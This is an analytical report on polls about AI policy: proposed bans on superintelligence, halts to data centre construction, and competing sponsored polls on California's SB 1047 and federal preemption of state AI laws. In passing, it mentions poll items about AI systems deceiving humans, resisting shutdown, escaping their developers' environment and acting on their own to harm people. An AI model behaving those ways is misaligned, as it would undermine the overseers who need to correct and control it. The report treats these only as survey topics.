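In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a pause in advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate beyond human control.

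Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

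An AI system that equalled an ordinary professional at many kinds of work would not be smarter than every human, but it might well meet the first part of that definition, because the summary doesn't specify whether AI must match an average person or the best expert. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that roughly equals people across most tasks. A ban that starts at "match" could therefore apply to products already on sale.

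Pollsters have mostly asked about AI that surpasses humans. A 2025 survey for FLI described AI that would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". A 2026 survey used the phrase "smarter than humans at nearly everything", and a British one used "smarter-than-human". Majorities against building such systems do not show that people would also forbid AI that only matches human abilities. The FLI survey is especially useful because it covered both.

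### The Future of Life Institute's survey

Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults for FLI by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm describes all respondents as randomly selected, but people chosen at random from a panel of volunteers would not be a random sample of the country. The reported margin of error, ±2.2 points, does not account for weighting.

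Respondents first read about "expert-level" AI, which could work independently and match skilled human experts at tasks such as diagnosing patients or running a company's strategy. They then read about "superhuman" AI, which could also improve itself and outmanoeuvre human organisations. Both descriptions mentioned the benefits proponents expected and the risks critics warned of. The second also said that many researchers thought AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in months or even weeks. Respondents read this striking claim just before giving their opinion.

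Respondents then said how they thought each kind of AI should be developed. The table combines the firm's results with the breakdown in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

| Respondents' position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
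| Position the firm classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

Nearly two-thirds of respondents did not want companies to build superhuman AI under present conditions, but fewer than half of them wanted a permanent ban. Even fewer respondents supported a permanent ban on expert-level AI, whose description is closer to the "match" part of the Sanders–Casar definition. Support for the bill could fall if voters understood that it might cover such systems.

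FLI's article highlights that only 5% supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". That 5% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. People who chose "normal business processes" arguably endorsed the status quo too, and including them raises the figure to about one in six.

In separate questions, respondents could support as many approaches to advanced AI as they liked. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support and 12% opposition. About as many respondents favoured regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release, and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe.

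The pause was not among the three most popular approaches. The third most popular was regulation like that of software, which companies can usually sell without approval. At least 37% of respondents (73 + 64 − 100) supported both slow development and an immediate pause, though a company cannot do both at once. Some of them presumably saw the two as acceptable alternatives, and others may have agreed with anything that sounded cautious. Among people who worked in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, yet 52% also supported unrestricted development. This looks like a tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes, although a survey of this size can't have included many AI workers.

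Another result suggests that the wording confused people. Respondents rated possible dangers of superhuman AI on a scale from a "very good" to a "very bad" reason not to develop it. Sixty-six percent rated human extinction a good reason and 23% a bad one. Many of the 23% probably meant that extinction would be bad, since it is hard to believe that nearly a quarter of Americans consider it a poor argument against a technology. If so, the survey understates how persuasive respondents found the risks, though the confusion would not affect the separate question about whether to develop the technology.

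People who knew more about AI were more cautious about developing it. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how accurately they judged what current AI could do. Among high scorers, 72% said superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait until it was safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. The test included questions about AI's ability to deceive humans and resist being shut down, so people who already believed such warnings would have scored higher. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that learning about AI turns people against superintelligence.

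### Who would decide when it is safe

If a ban lasts until AI is safe, someone has to decide when it is safe. Respondents' top choices to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI were international scientific organisations and national regulatory agencies, followed by independent scientific organisations and then AI companies. Respondents with low knowledge scores put AI companies first. The Sanders–Casar bill partly fits the majority's preferences, since a new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban with advice from a board of experts. But the agency could not lift the part of the ban that covers superintelligence, because the sponsors want that part to be permanent.

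FLI itself campaigns for a ban that could be lifted. The statement its supporters signed, quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be developed safely and "strong public buy-in". Polls would be an obvious way to measure buy-in, and an FLI press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), already uses one to argue that this condition has not been met. If polls helped decide when to lift the ban, the wording of their questions would affect how long it lasted, and both sides would have a strong interest in that wording.

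Many people who oppose superhuman AI expect it to be developed anyway. In the FLI survey, 67% thought it would be developed, while 23% thought technical limits or governments would prevent it. Since 64% wanted developers to wait or stop, at least 31% of respondents (64 + 67 − 100) must have wanted this and still expected superhuman AI to be developed.

### The poll on the Sanders–Casar bill

Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill in September 2026, before its formal introduction in Congress. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and supporters of other parties, and 63% among Republicans.

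According to Common Dreams, the question asked for a single answer on both temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligence. Because the question was double-barrelled, support for the ban alone could be very different from the reported result.

A 68% yes vote for the package could reflect very different levels of support for a permanent ban. For example, 30% of voters might want both measures (the same share that wanted to rule out superhuman AI in the FLI survey), while another 38% want only the pause but would accept the ban to get it. In that case, only 30% would actually want the ban. Alternatively, 68% might want both measures, while another 12% want only the ban but dislike the pause enough to answer no. Support for the ban would then be 80%. Opposition is just as hard to interpret, since some of the 25% may have objected to only one of the measures.

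Earlier polls make it more plausible that respondents backed the package for its pause than for its permanent ban. A pause alone had 67% support in Verasight's 2025 survey and 64% in FLI's, so it could account for nearly all the support for the package. The permanent ban apparently deterred few people, but that doesn't show that they wanted it.

A combined question is a reasonable way to measure support for this bill, because members of Congress would vote on the whole text. It is much less useful to a legislator deciding which half to keep in a compromise. The question also doesn't mention that Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who break or evade the rules and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Including these penalties might raise or lower support. Republican support may also depend on whether respondents know that Sanders, a prominent left-wing senator,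 is behind the proposal.

### Opposition to companies building superintelligence

A second survey by Bryson Gillette avoided the problem of joining two measures. The firm surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026 and published the results in October. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the survey defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. The survey also found that 61% expected humans to have little or no control over such a system.

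Voters can oppose companies building superintelligence without supporting a law against it. Some may doubt that a ban would work or distrust the government that would enforce it, and others may want a public laboratory to build superintelligence instead. People are also much more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden, so support for a legal ban could be several points below 58%. The result is still good evidence that most voters do not want superintelligence, which leading AI companies say they are trying to build.

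### Polls in Britain

British opinion was already sceptical in 2024. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, reports that 21% of UK adults thought creating superintelligence was a good idea. It also reports that 40% did not know leading AI laboratories were trying to create it, so many respondents were probably judging an unfamiliar idea.

YouGov asked more directly about prohibition in its January 2025 poll for ControlAI, and found that 60% of British adults supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. Support was higher for two narrower bans, at 63% for AI that could make itself more powerful and 75% for AI that could escape the environment in which its developers ran it. People seem more willing to ban an alarming behaviour than a high level of ability, perhaps because a very capable system could also cure diseases. A ban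 on AI that could escape or improve itself might therefore be more popular than a ban on AI smarter than humans, even if it affected many of the same systems.

*The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that an even larger share, 87%, backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Since 60% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI, at least 47% of respondents (87 + 60 − 100) supported both measures. At least 78% of the ban's supporters therefore also wanted proof of safety for AI in general. They may have seen the two as parts of one policy, with rules for ordinary AI and a ban on the most capable systems. But respondents did not have to choose between the two, so the results can't show how many would have given up the ban in exchange for strict rules.

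ControlAI's summary also reports that 73% favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence". Respondents could have supported that because they wanted development to stop, or only because they wanted it to slow down. The 73% is therefore weak evidence of support for a ban, and the 60% is more informative.

These polls came well before Britain had a bill on the subject. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced one on 8 September 2026 that would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties signed a letter of support, which ControlAI published. The government said it did not support the bill. The 2025 result suggests that the bill's aim was popular, but respondents had not heard the government's objections or considered what would happen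 if other countries went ahead.

### Prohibition or binding standards

The majorities who oppose superintelligence may want it prohibited, or they may object only to companies building it without rules, in which case binding standards would satisfy them. The table shows how much the answers depend on what would be stopped and for how long.

| Poll | What respondents considered | How long it would last | Support |
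|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette for FLI, 2025 | Not developing superhuman AI | Permanently | 30% |
| Bryson Gillette for FLI, 2025 | Not developing superhuman AI | Permanently, or until proven safe | 64% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence | Temporary pause, permanent ban | 68% |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Opposing companies that build superintelligence | Not reported | 58% |
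| YouGov for ControlAI, UK, January 2025 | Outlawing smarter-than-human AI | Not reported | 60% |

The British 60% and the American 58% are the best evidence that people want prohibition, because both come from questions about superintelligence itself, without a pause or another popular measure added. The British respondents could also support strict safety rules in the same survey, yet most supported outlawing smarter-than-human AI.

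However, permanent prohibition has majority support only when polls combine it with a pause. When FLI's respondents could choose between "never" and "not until it is safe", slightly more chose the second. This result is especially credible because FLI campaigns for a prohibition and had no obvious reason to want a low figure for "never". When the AI Policy Institute compared a ban with mandatory standards, respondents also preferred the standards by about three to one.

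Other polls that seem to support the case for standards are less relevant than they look, because their questions covered more than superintelligence. CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people but would rather slow AI than stop it. That preference was about AI in general, and a person can reject a halt to all development while still wanting to forbid superintelligence. The ban in the AI Policy Institute's question was similarly broad, covering anything more powerful than existing systems.

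Some surveys did not offer a ban as an option. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that in August 2026, 59% wanted strict regulation of AI because of its risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. In Britain, Diffusion's *UK Compass* survey of December 2025 found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 10% preferred voluntary guidelines. People who wanted a ban would presumably have chosen the stricter answer in both surveys. The results show that few people want AI left to the companies, whether or not they would support a ban.

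A prohibition that could be lifted best fits the evidence. Most people do not want companies to build superintelligence now, but only about three in ten Americans clearly want to rule it out forever. Such a prohibition is closer to FLI's statement than to the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill.

In practice, a policy of prohibiting superintelligence "until it is proven safe" might be hard to tell apart from a ban. If the law required developers to prove that a superintelligent system was safe, and nobody knew how, the system could not legally be built until someone worked out how. A weaker standard, such as passing a fixed set of tests, might allow it within a few years. Respondents who chose "until it is proven safe" could have meant either standard, and the difference between the two matters at least as much as the difference between a standard and a ban.

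## Stopping data centre construction

Data centres are large buildings full of computers that store data and train and run AI models. They use about 4.4% of American electricity, according to Fortune (2026). Voters can easily picture a halt to their construction, and officials can easily check one because anyone can see whether a company is building a data centre. By contrast, experts could argue for years over whether a superintelligent system is safe.

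In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would pause the construction and expansion of data centres used for AI nationwide. Draeger (2026), in *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, considers it very unlikely to become law soon. Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026), in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, report that more than 50 counties had already banned data centres by late May, nearly all of them for a short period. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt a project that one town had already approved. In November, the side favouring restrictions won 46 of 47 local votes on data centres, according to Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*.

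### Opposition near home

In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 65% of adults opposed "the building of an AI data center" in their community and 24% supported it. By late September, opposition had reached 72%, according to Claims Journal. The margin of error on the difference between the two polls is about ±4.8 points, so the 7-point rise probably isn't due to chance alone.

Three other series show larger increases: those in Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

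| Pollster | Where the data centre would be | Opposed in the earlier poll | Opposed in the later poll | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson College Polling | In or near the community | 42% (December 2025) | 63% (July 2026) | 21 points |
| Politico | Within three miles of home | 28% (January 2026) | 50% (October 2026) | 22 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | In the area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | 12 points |
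| Quinnipiac University Poll | In the community | 65% (March 2026) | 72% (September 2026) | 7 points |

The series that began in winter rose most, which suggests that opinion shifted fastest early in the year. Many people had no opinion in December 2025, when the Navigator Research report *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found that 36% of registered voters supported a local data centre, 32% opposed one and 32% were unsure. Most had heard little or nothing about the subject.

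Differences in the answer options explain some of the variation in opposition between polls. Opposition was 16 points lower in the spring survey described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) than in Quinnipiac's March poll, but Annenberg let people take a neutral position, and 30% did. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed in Annenberg's survey and 73% in Quinnipiac's. The share was similar, at 71%, in the Economist/YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, which found 60% opposed and 24% in favour.

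The main exception is a survey by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI laboratories, which found that 38% would support a data centre near their home and 34% would oppose one, according to Axios (2026). The firm's clients need data centres, but slanted questions are not an obvious explanation for this result, because the same survey also found strong support for halting construction.

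Americans are more opposed to local data centres than to some other industrial facilities. Gallup found in March that 71% opposed a local AI data centre, while 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. A study by Harvard's Salata Institute found less opposition. On its scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centres scored 0.51, above petrochemical plants (0.37) but below car factories (0.57) and e-commerce warehouses (0.61).

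### A halt across a state or the country

Fewer people oppose data centres when they are further away. In a Stockton University poll that Lundry cites, 65% of New Jersey voters opposed data centres in their own town and 52% opposed them in the state. They split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally. The Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh the Benefits* (2026) found a smaller drop, from 72% for the respondent's own town to 62% for the state. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 60% opposed a new data centre in their community, while 48% thought new data centres were bad for the country.

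People who think data centres are bad for the country may not want the government to stop their construction, so polls that asked about stopping it are a more direct measure of support for a halt.

| Poll (2026) | Proposal | For | Against | Neither or unsure | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, March | National ban | 35% | 20% | 45% | 64% |
| Morning Consult, June | Stop building to reduce electricity demand, or keep building and increase supply | 45% | 38% | about 17% | 54% |
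| Milltown Partners, summer | Moratorium on new data centres | 49% | 16% | 35% | 75% |
| Marquette Law School, August | One-year ban (Wisconsin voters) | 67% | 33% | 0% | 67% |

In the three broader polls, more people favoured a halt than opposed it, but supporters were not a majority. Temporary halts had more support in individual states. The Wisconsin result, reported in *Poll finds two-thirds of voters favor one-year ban on data center construction* (WisBusiness, 2026), is one example. *Most NJ voters want temporary halt to building data centers, poll finds* (Friedman, 2026) reports that 65% of New Jersey voters favoured a temporary halt in a poll sponsored by a construction union. In Oregon, 66% favoured one, including 77% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans (OPB, 2026).

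An end date probably makes a halt easier to support. The Wisconsin poll also recorded no undecided voters. Morning Consult's result was the closest, perhaps because its question offered another way to deal with electricity demand. Some voters also seem to see this as a local issue. Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers*, from July, found a majority against having a data centre nearby but little support for Congress getting involved.

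Some people want a general halt but would accept a data centre near them. In the survey by Clark and colleagues, about 10% of respondents supported some kind of ban and also supported a data centre proposed for their county. The researchers conclude that these people did not grasp what a ban would mean, but some may have reasoned that if companies were going to build anyway, their county might as well have the jobs. In the Milltown Partners survey, 49% supported a moratorium and 34% opposed a data centre near home, so at least 15% supported the moratorium without opposing a local project.

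### The same ban against two alternatives

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute tested how much opposition to local data centres depends on AI rules. It asked likely voters to choose between a ban on new data centres in their community and data centres with "no AI-specific regulation". Two questions later, it asked them to choose between an identically worded ban and data centres "with AI guardrails".

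| Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, when the alternative had no AI rules | 57% | 63% | 49% | 59% |
| Ban, when the alternative had AI guardrails | 38% | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Data centres with AI guardrails, when the alternative was the ban | 47% | 44% | 54% | 42% |

Support for the ban fell by 19 points, from 57% to 38%, and by nearly the same amount in each party. If nobody switched the other way, from allowing an unregulated data centre to banning a regulated one, then about a third of the ban's supporters preferred a data centre once AI rules came with it, and the other two thirds still wanted none. Another seven points moved from "not sure" to accepting the regulated data centre.

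This result is more modest than the one in the AI Policy Institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026). The institute concludes that opposition depends less on data centres themselves than on whether they come with rules, but most of the ban's supporters still supported it when rules were an option. The institute also describes the 47% as majority support. It reports that more than 70% of each party would accept a local data centre with guardrails, but that figure comes from a question whose two options both allowed data centres. When respondents could refuse the data centre, Democrats split evenly.

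The result also doesn't show which rules mattered. The question listed several possible guardrails, from rules on safety, security and openness to defences against extreme risks and help for workers, such as retraining. A respondent who feared unemployment might have switched because of the retraining alone. None of these measures would lower electricity bills, save water or reduce noise.

The order of the questions and answers may have made the fall look larger or smaller than it was. The questionnaire lists the ban second in the first pairing and first in the later one. People tend to favour the first answer, so if every respondent saw that order, it would have raised support for the ban in the later pairing, and the true fall would be larger. But between the two pairings, 73% picked regulated data centres over unregulated ones, and some may have repeated that answer out of consistency,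 which would exaggerate the fall. The survey had also already asked many questions about the dangers of AI, so respondents were probably thinking more about AI rules than they would at a council meeting about a building site.

A useful third version would have offered data centres with guaranteed electricity prices and no AI rules, which other polls suggest would have drawn many people away from the ban. In December 2025, Russell and colleagues tested two replies to an argument for building more data centres. A reply that accepted construction but demanded protection for consumers and the environment had a net rating of +44, while one that called for slowing or stopping construction had +4. The Rainey Center found that 56% supported and 14% opposed a pledge that technology companies would generate their own power so that local prices were not affected, and 61% wanted Congress to make it binding.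 *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that promises on electricity costs and the local environment also weaken support for statewide moratoriums.

Money might persuade some opponents as well. For the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), researchers at the University of Virginia asked people who did not support a local data centre how large a one-off tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% wanted more than $1 million. Answers to a hypothetical offer are a poor guide to what people would accept, but they suggest that many opponents could be won over by terms unrelated to AI.

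### Reasons for opposition

Electricity comes first in most polls on the subject, but the lists of reasons differ, and some leave out AI.

| Poll | What respondents were asked | Electricity | Water | Noise | AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Reasons for opposing a local AI data centre, from a list of three | 72% | 64% | 41% | Not offered |
| Clark and colleagues, March 2026 | Biggest environmental concern | over 45% | 27% | 5% | Not offered |
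| Gallup, spring 2026 | Concerns about local construction | 18% | 18% | Not reported | 14% |
| TrueDot.ai, October 2026 | Worries about data centres | 23% (bills), 15% (grid strain) | 13% | Not reported | 15% |

Quinnipiac let people who opposed data centres give several reasons, so its percentages are much higher than those in the other polls. It gave them no way to mention AI, so its results can't show how much dislike of AI contributes to the opposition. In the polls where AI was a possible answer, about one in seven opponents gave it. Draeger reports the Gallup figures, and Lundry reports those from TrueDot.ai, whose survey OpenAI paid for.

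Rising power bills help explain the concern about electricity. Lundry argues that data centres became the part of the rising cost of living that voters could see and vote against. In the Harvard study, 66% expected a data centre to raise electricity prices, though the Salata Institute found that people also considered other factors. Opponents who explained their views in their own words to the National Security Institute most often mentioned "water", "resources" and "environment".

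Jobs are the main argument for building data centres. Quinnipiac found that 77% of supporters cited job creation and 53% cited tax revenue. Opponents doubt the benefit, and Third Way reports scepticism that data centres would bring communities meaningful jobs or revenue. When the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll asked New Jersey residents to weigh jobs and taxes against resource use and higher bills, 55% thought the drawbacks were greater and 11% thought the benefits were.

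AI may still be a common secondary reason. The National Security Institute also asked people how far five factors, including AI development, had influenced their view. Nearly 80% of opponents, and about as many supporters, said they had considered all five. This probably overstates the role of AI, because people rating a list of factors can easily say that each one mattered.

### Whether opponents want AI safety

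Some researchers think local objections reflect an underlying judgement about AI. In a randomised experiment for the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), the Virginia team compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. It concluded that people judged the other facilities on their own merits but judged data centres by their view of the AI industry. A survey described by Redmond Channel Partner (2026) likewise attributes opposition mainly to concerns about AI, large technology companies and economic fairness. KFGO reports that only 8% of opponents in the Milltown Partners survey knew of a data centre near their home, so most were not reacting to one nearby.

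An opinion of the AI industry is different from support for AI safety. Someone may resent the industry's wealth or its effect on jobs but have no view on testing models for dangerous abilities.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's repeated survey is the best evidence against equating opposition to data centres with opposition to AI. Between the spring and the summer, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%. Neither of these changes in views on AI was statistically significant. Growing concern about AI therefore can't easily explain the growth in opposition to data centres, though a steady dislike of AI could still explain some of the overall opposition.

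Annenberg's results on AI use also suggest that views of AI are only weakly linked to opposition to local data centres. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users opposed local data centres. The link may have been stronger earlier, when fewer people had an opinion. In December 2025, Russell and colleagues found that people with a favourable view of AI supported a local data centre by 52% to 21%, a much wider margin than among the public overall.

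Opposition to data centres also depends on distance. In the Stockton poll, it was 25 points lower for the nation than for the respondent's own town. People who object on safety grounds should oppose data centres everywhere, because a dangerous AI model is no safer if it is trained in another state. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement also separate local and national concerns. In a CNBC poll, they preferred continued AI development to a pause by 55% to 27%, but opposed a data centre within ten miles of home by 40% to 29%, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

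In the Oregon poll, 89% of voters supported safety tests and state monitoring of the most powerful models, and 66% supported temporarily blocking AI data centres. At least 55% (89 + 66 − 100) must therefore have supported both. At least 23% (89 − 66) supported the safety measures but not blocking data centres, which is about two thirds of the voters who did not support blocking them. Most people on either side of the data centre question therefore want safety tests, so their position on data centres is a poor guide to their view of AI safety.

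Campaigners can still argue for treating the two causes as allied. Companies need data centres to train and run advanced AI, so a national halt would slow them down whatever its supporters' motives. Critics of the opposition make the same connection. In Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds* (2026), the president of the think tank ITIF argues that a country cannot lead in AI while opposing its infrastructure. Opposition to data centres also brings in Republicans who might not join a campaign about superintelligence. Sanders has sponsored both a construction halt and a superintelligence ban.

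The main argument against an alliance is that each side would settle for something different. A company that built its own power plant and used little water could win over many neighbours without testing any models. Strict testing rules would leave bills unchanged, and two thirds of the ban's supporters in the AI Policy Institute's poll were not swayed by AI guardrails. Local bans can also push construction elsewhere. Clark and colleagues note that companies are already moving into new areas, and that Utah approved the largest data centre yet in May. Safety campaigners could also lose support by joining an alliance, since people who want AI tested but welcome the jobs from a data centre might stay away from a campaign that also opposed data centres.

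## Two disputes polled by both sides: California's SB 1047 and preemption of state AI laws

In two American disputes, supporters and opponents of the same measure each paid for polls, so readers can better judge how much the results depend on each side's wording. One dispute was over SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. The other is over preemption, a federal law or rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Congress has debated preemption since 2025.

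### SB 1047 as each side described it

SB 1047 would have required any company that spent more than $100 million on training an AI model to test it and follow a written plan for preventing mass casualties or damage. California's attorney general could have sued a developer that ignored its plan or fell short of industry best practice if its model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. People called the bill everything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian", according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

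Supporters of SB 1047 commissioned the first poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), in May 2024 through the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill. Respondents read that companies would have to test their most powerful systems for risks of "catastrophic harm to society", such as a shutdown of the power grid, and add "reasonable safeguards" if they found any. They read no argument against the proposal. Support was 77% overall and 73% among Republicans. Overall support rose to 82% after respondents learned more about the main provisions.

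The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, ran its poll from 9 to 12 August. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, and said how important it was for the state to lead the industry. They then read that SB 1047 would create a state agency and could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some people thought such rules would drive companies and jobs out of California. The question did not mention safety tests or catastrophes. Only 28% supported "a proposal like SB 1047".

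The AI Policy Institute, which wanted the bill to pass, gave arguments from both sides in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The question mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons as reasons for the bill. The arguments against it were that supporters were "fear mongering", that the policy would create "red tape" and push companies out of California, and that small and open-source developers would suffer most. The bill still had 59% support.

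| Poll (2024) | Sponsor's position | Respondents | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | For | 800 likely voters | 77% | Not published | – |
| AI Policy Institute, July | For | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% | 75% |
| AI Policy Institute, early August | For | 1,000 voters | 65% | 25% | 72% |
| Rosenblatt, August | Against | 1,005 likely voters | 28% | 46% | 38% |
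| AI Policy Institute with a critic of the bill, September | Mixed | 1,018 likely voters | 62% | 25% | 71% |
| YouGov for Economic Security Project Action, September | For | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 78% | 12% | 87% |
| USC and partner universities, September | None | 1,685 likely voters | 57% | 15% | 79% |

The balance of opinion hardly changed between the AI Policy Institute's July and early August polls, which were less than a month apart. Support rose by six points and opposition by five, because fewer people were unsure.

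The best check on the sponsored polls is USC's *State poll* (2024), which several California universities ran as part of a general election survey. The universities had no stake in the bill, and the 57% support they found is close to the AI Policy Institute's July figure. But the press release describes SB 1047 only as requiring developers to adopt safety measures, which is the most popular way to describe it. When the AI Policy Institute asked about the bill's provisions separately in July, 74% supported safety measures, 70% supported liability for catastrophic harm and 53% supported a new state division to oversee compliance. No provision had less support than the new division, which the Chamber's question described first.

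### What each side said about the other's question

The Chamber gave its result to Politico's California newsletter just before the final votes, but published the questions only later that day. A spokeswoman told The American Prospect that the wording came directly from the bill and highlighted its financial penalties. This defence is partly fair, because the penalties were real and the bill included a new oversight body when the poll began. But the phrase "small startup companies" was misleading, because the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training, which was more than the estimated cost of any model then known.

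Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, called the Chamber's question a "manipulative push poll question" about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Strictly, a push poll is a fake survey meant to spread a message, whereas the Chamber's firm collected and reported answers. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, another co-sponsor, said it was telling that even such leading questions had not produced a majority against the bill. However, 26% of respondents chose "neutral", and 62% of those who took a side were opposed, which weakens her point.

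The AI Policy Institute's polls also had critics. In September the institute wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. According to *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the main question mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It also included the argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI. In the poll, 62% were in favour of the bill and 25% were against.

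Although an opponent helped write it, the question left out fines and job losses, the arguments the Chamber had relied on. But the July question had mentioned companies leaving the state, and supporters still outnumbered opponents three to one. The Chamber's figure was therefore probably low more because its question left out the case for the bill and described who would pay than because it raised the threat of companies leaving.

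Support looked weaker later in the joint survey. After reading more arguments, 54% agreed more with the bill's supporters and 28% with its opponents. When the survey listed prominent people and organisations on each side, the figures were 48% and 33%. Most of the drop from 54% to 48% came from Democrats, whose agreement with the supporters fell from 61% to 50%, while Republicans' agreement went from 46% to 47%. The list of opponents included Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, both Democrats, and the list of supporters included Elon Musk. Some Democrats apparently responded to the names, though the surrounding text also changed.

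The results also depended heavily on whether respondents could say they were unsure. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) used almost the same description as the May poll and found 78% support, with 10% not sure. It then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, without a "not sure" option, and 80% said he should sign. The group's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) put the higher figure in its headline. When the AI Policy Institute asked Californians in July whether Newsom should sign, 52% said yes, 14% said no and 34% were not sure. Only 47% wanted their state representatives to vote for the bill, although 59% had said they supported it.

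The results of the opposing sides' polls also differ on whether California should act at all. In the Chamber's survey, 51% said AI safety policy was best handled at the federal level and 25% preferred the state level. In the joint survey, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% thought only the federal government should regulate AI. These results are compatible, because someone can prefer a federal law and still want California to act while there isn't one.

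### Preemption as a block on the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July (Common Sense Media, *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban*, 2025). Republican leaders considered adding preemption to a defence bill that November. In December President Trump signed an executive order calling for proposals for a national framework that would override conflicting state laws, and the White House sent its recommendations to Congress in 2026 (National Governors Association, *In Summary*, 2026).

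Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, commissioned a poll of 1,022 voters while the House was considering the moratorium. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed putting a ten-year block on state AI regulation in the budget bill, as did 50% of Republicans. Mahoning Matters reports that 25% supported it.

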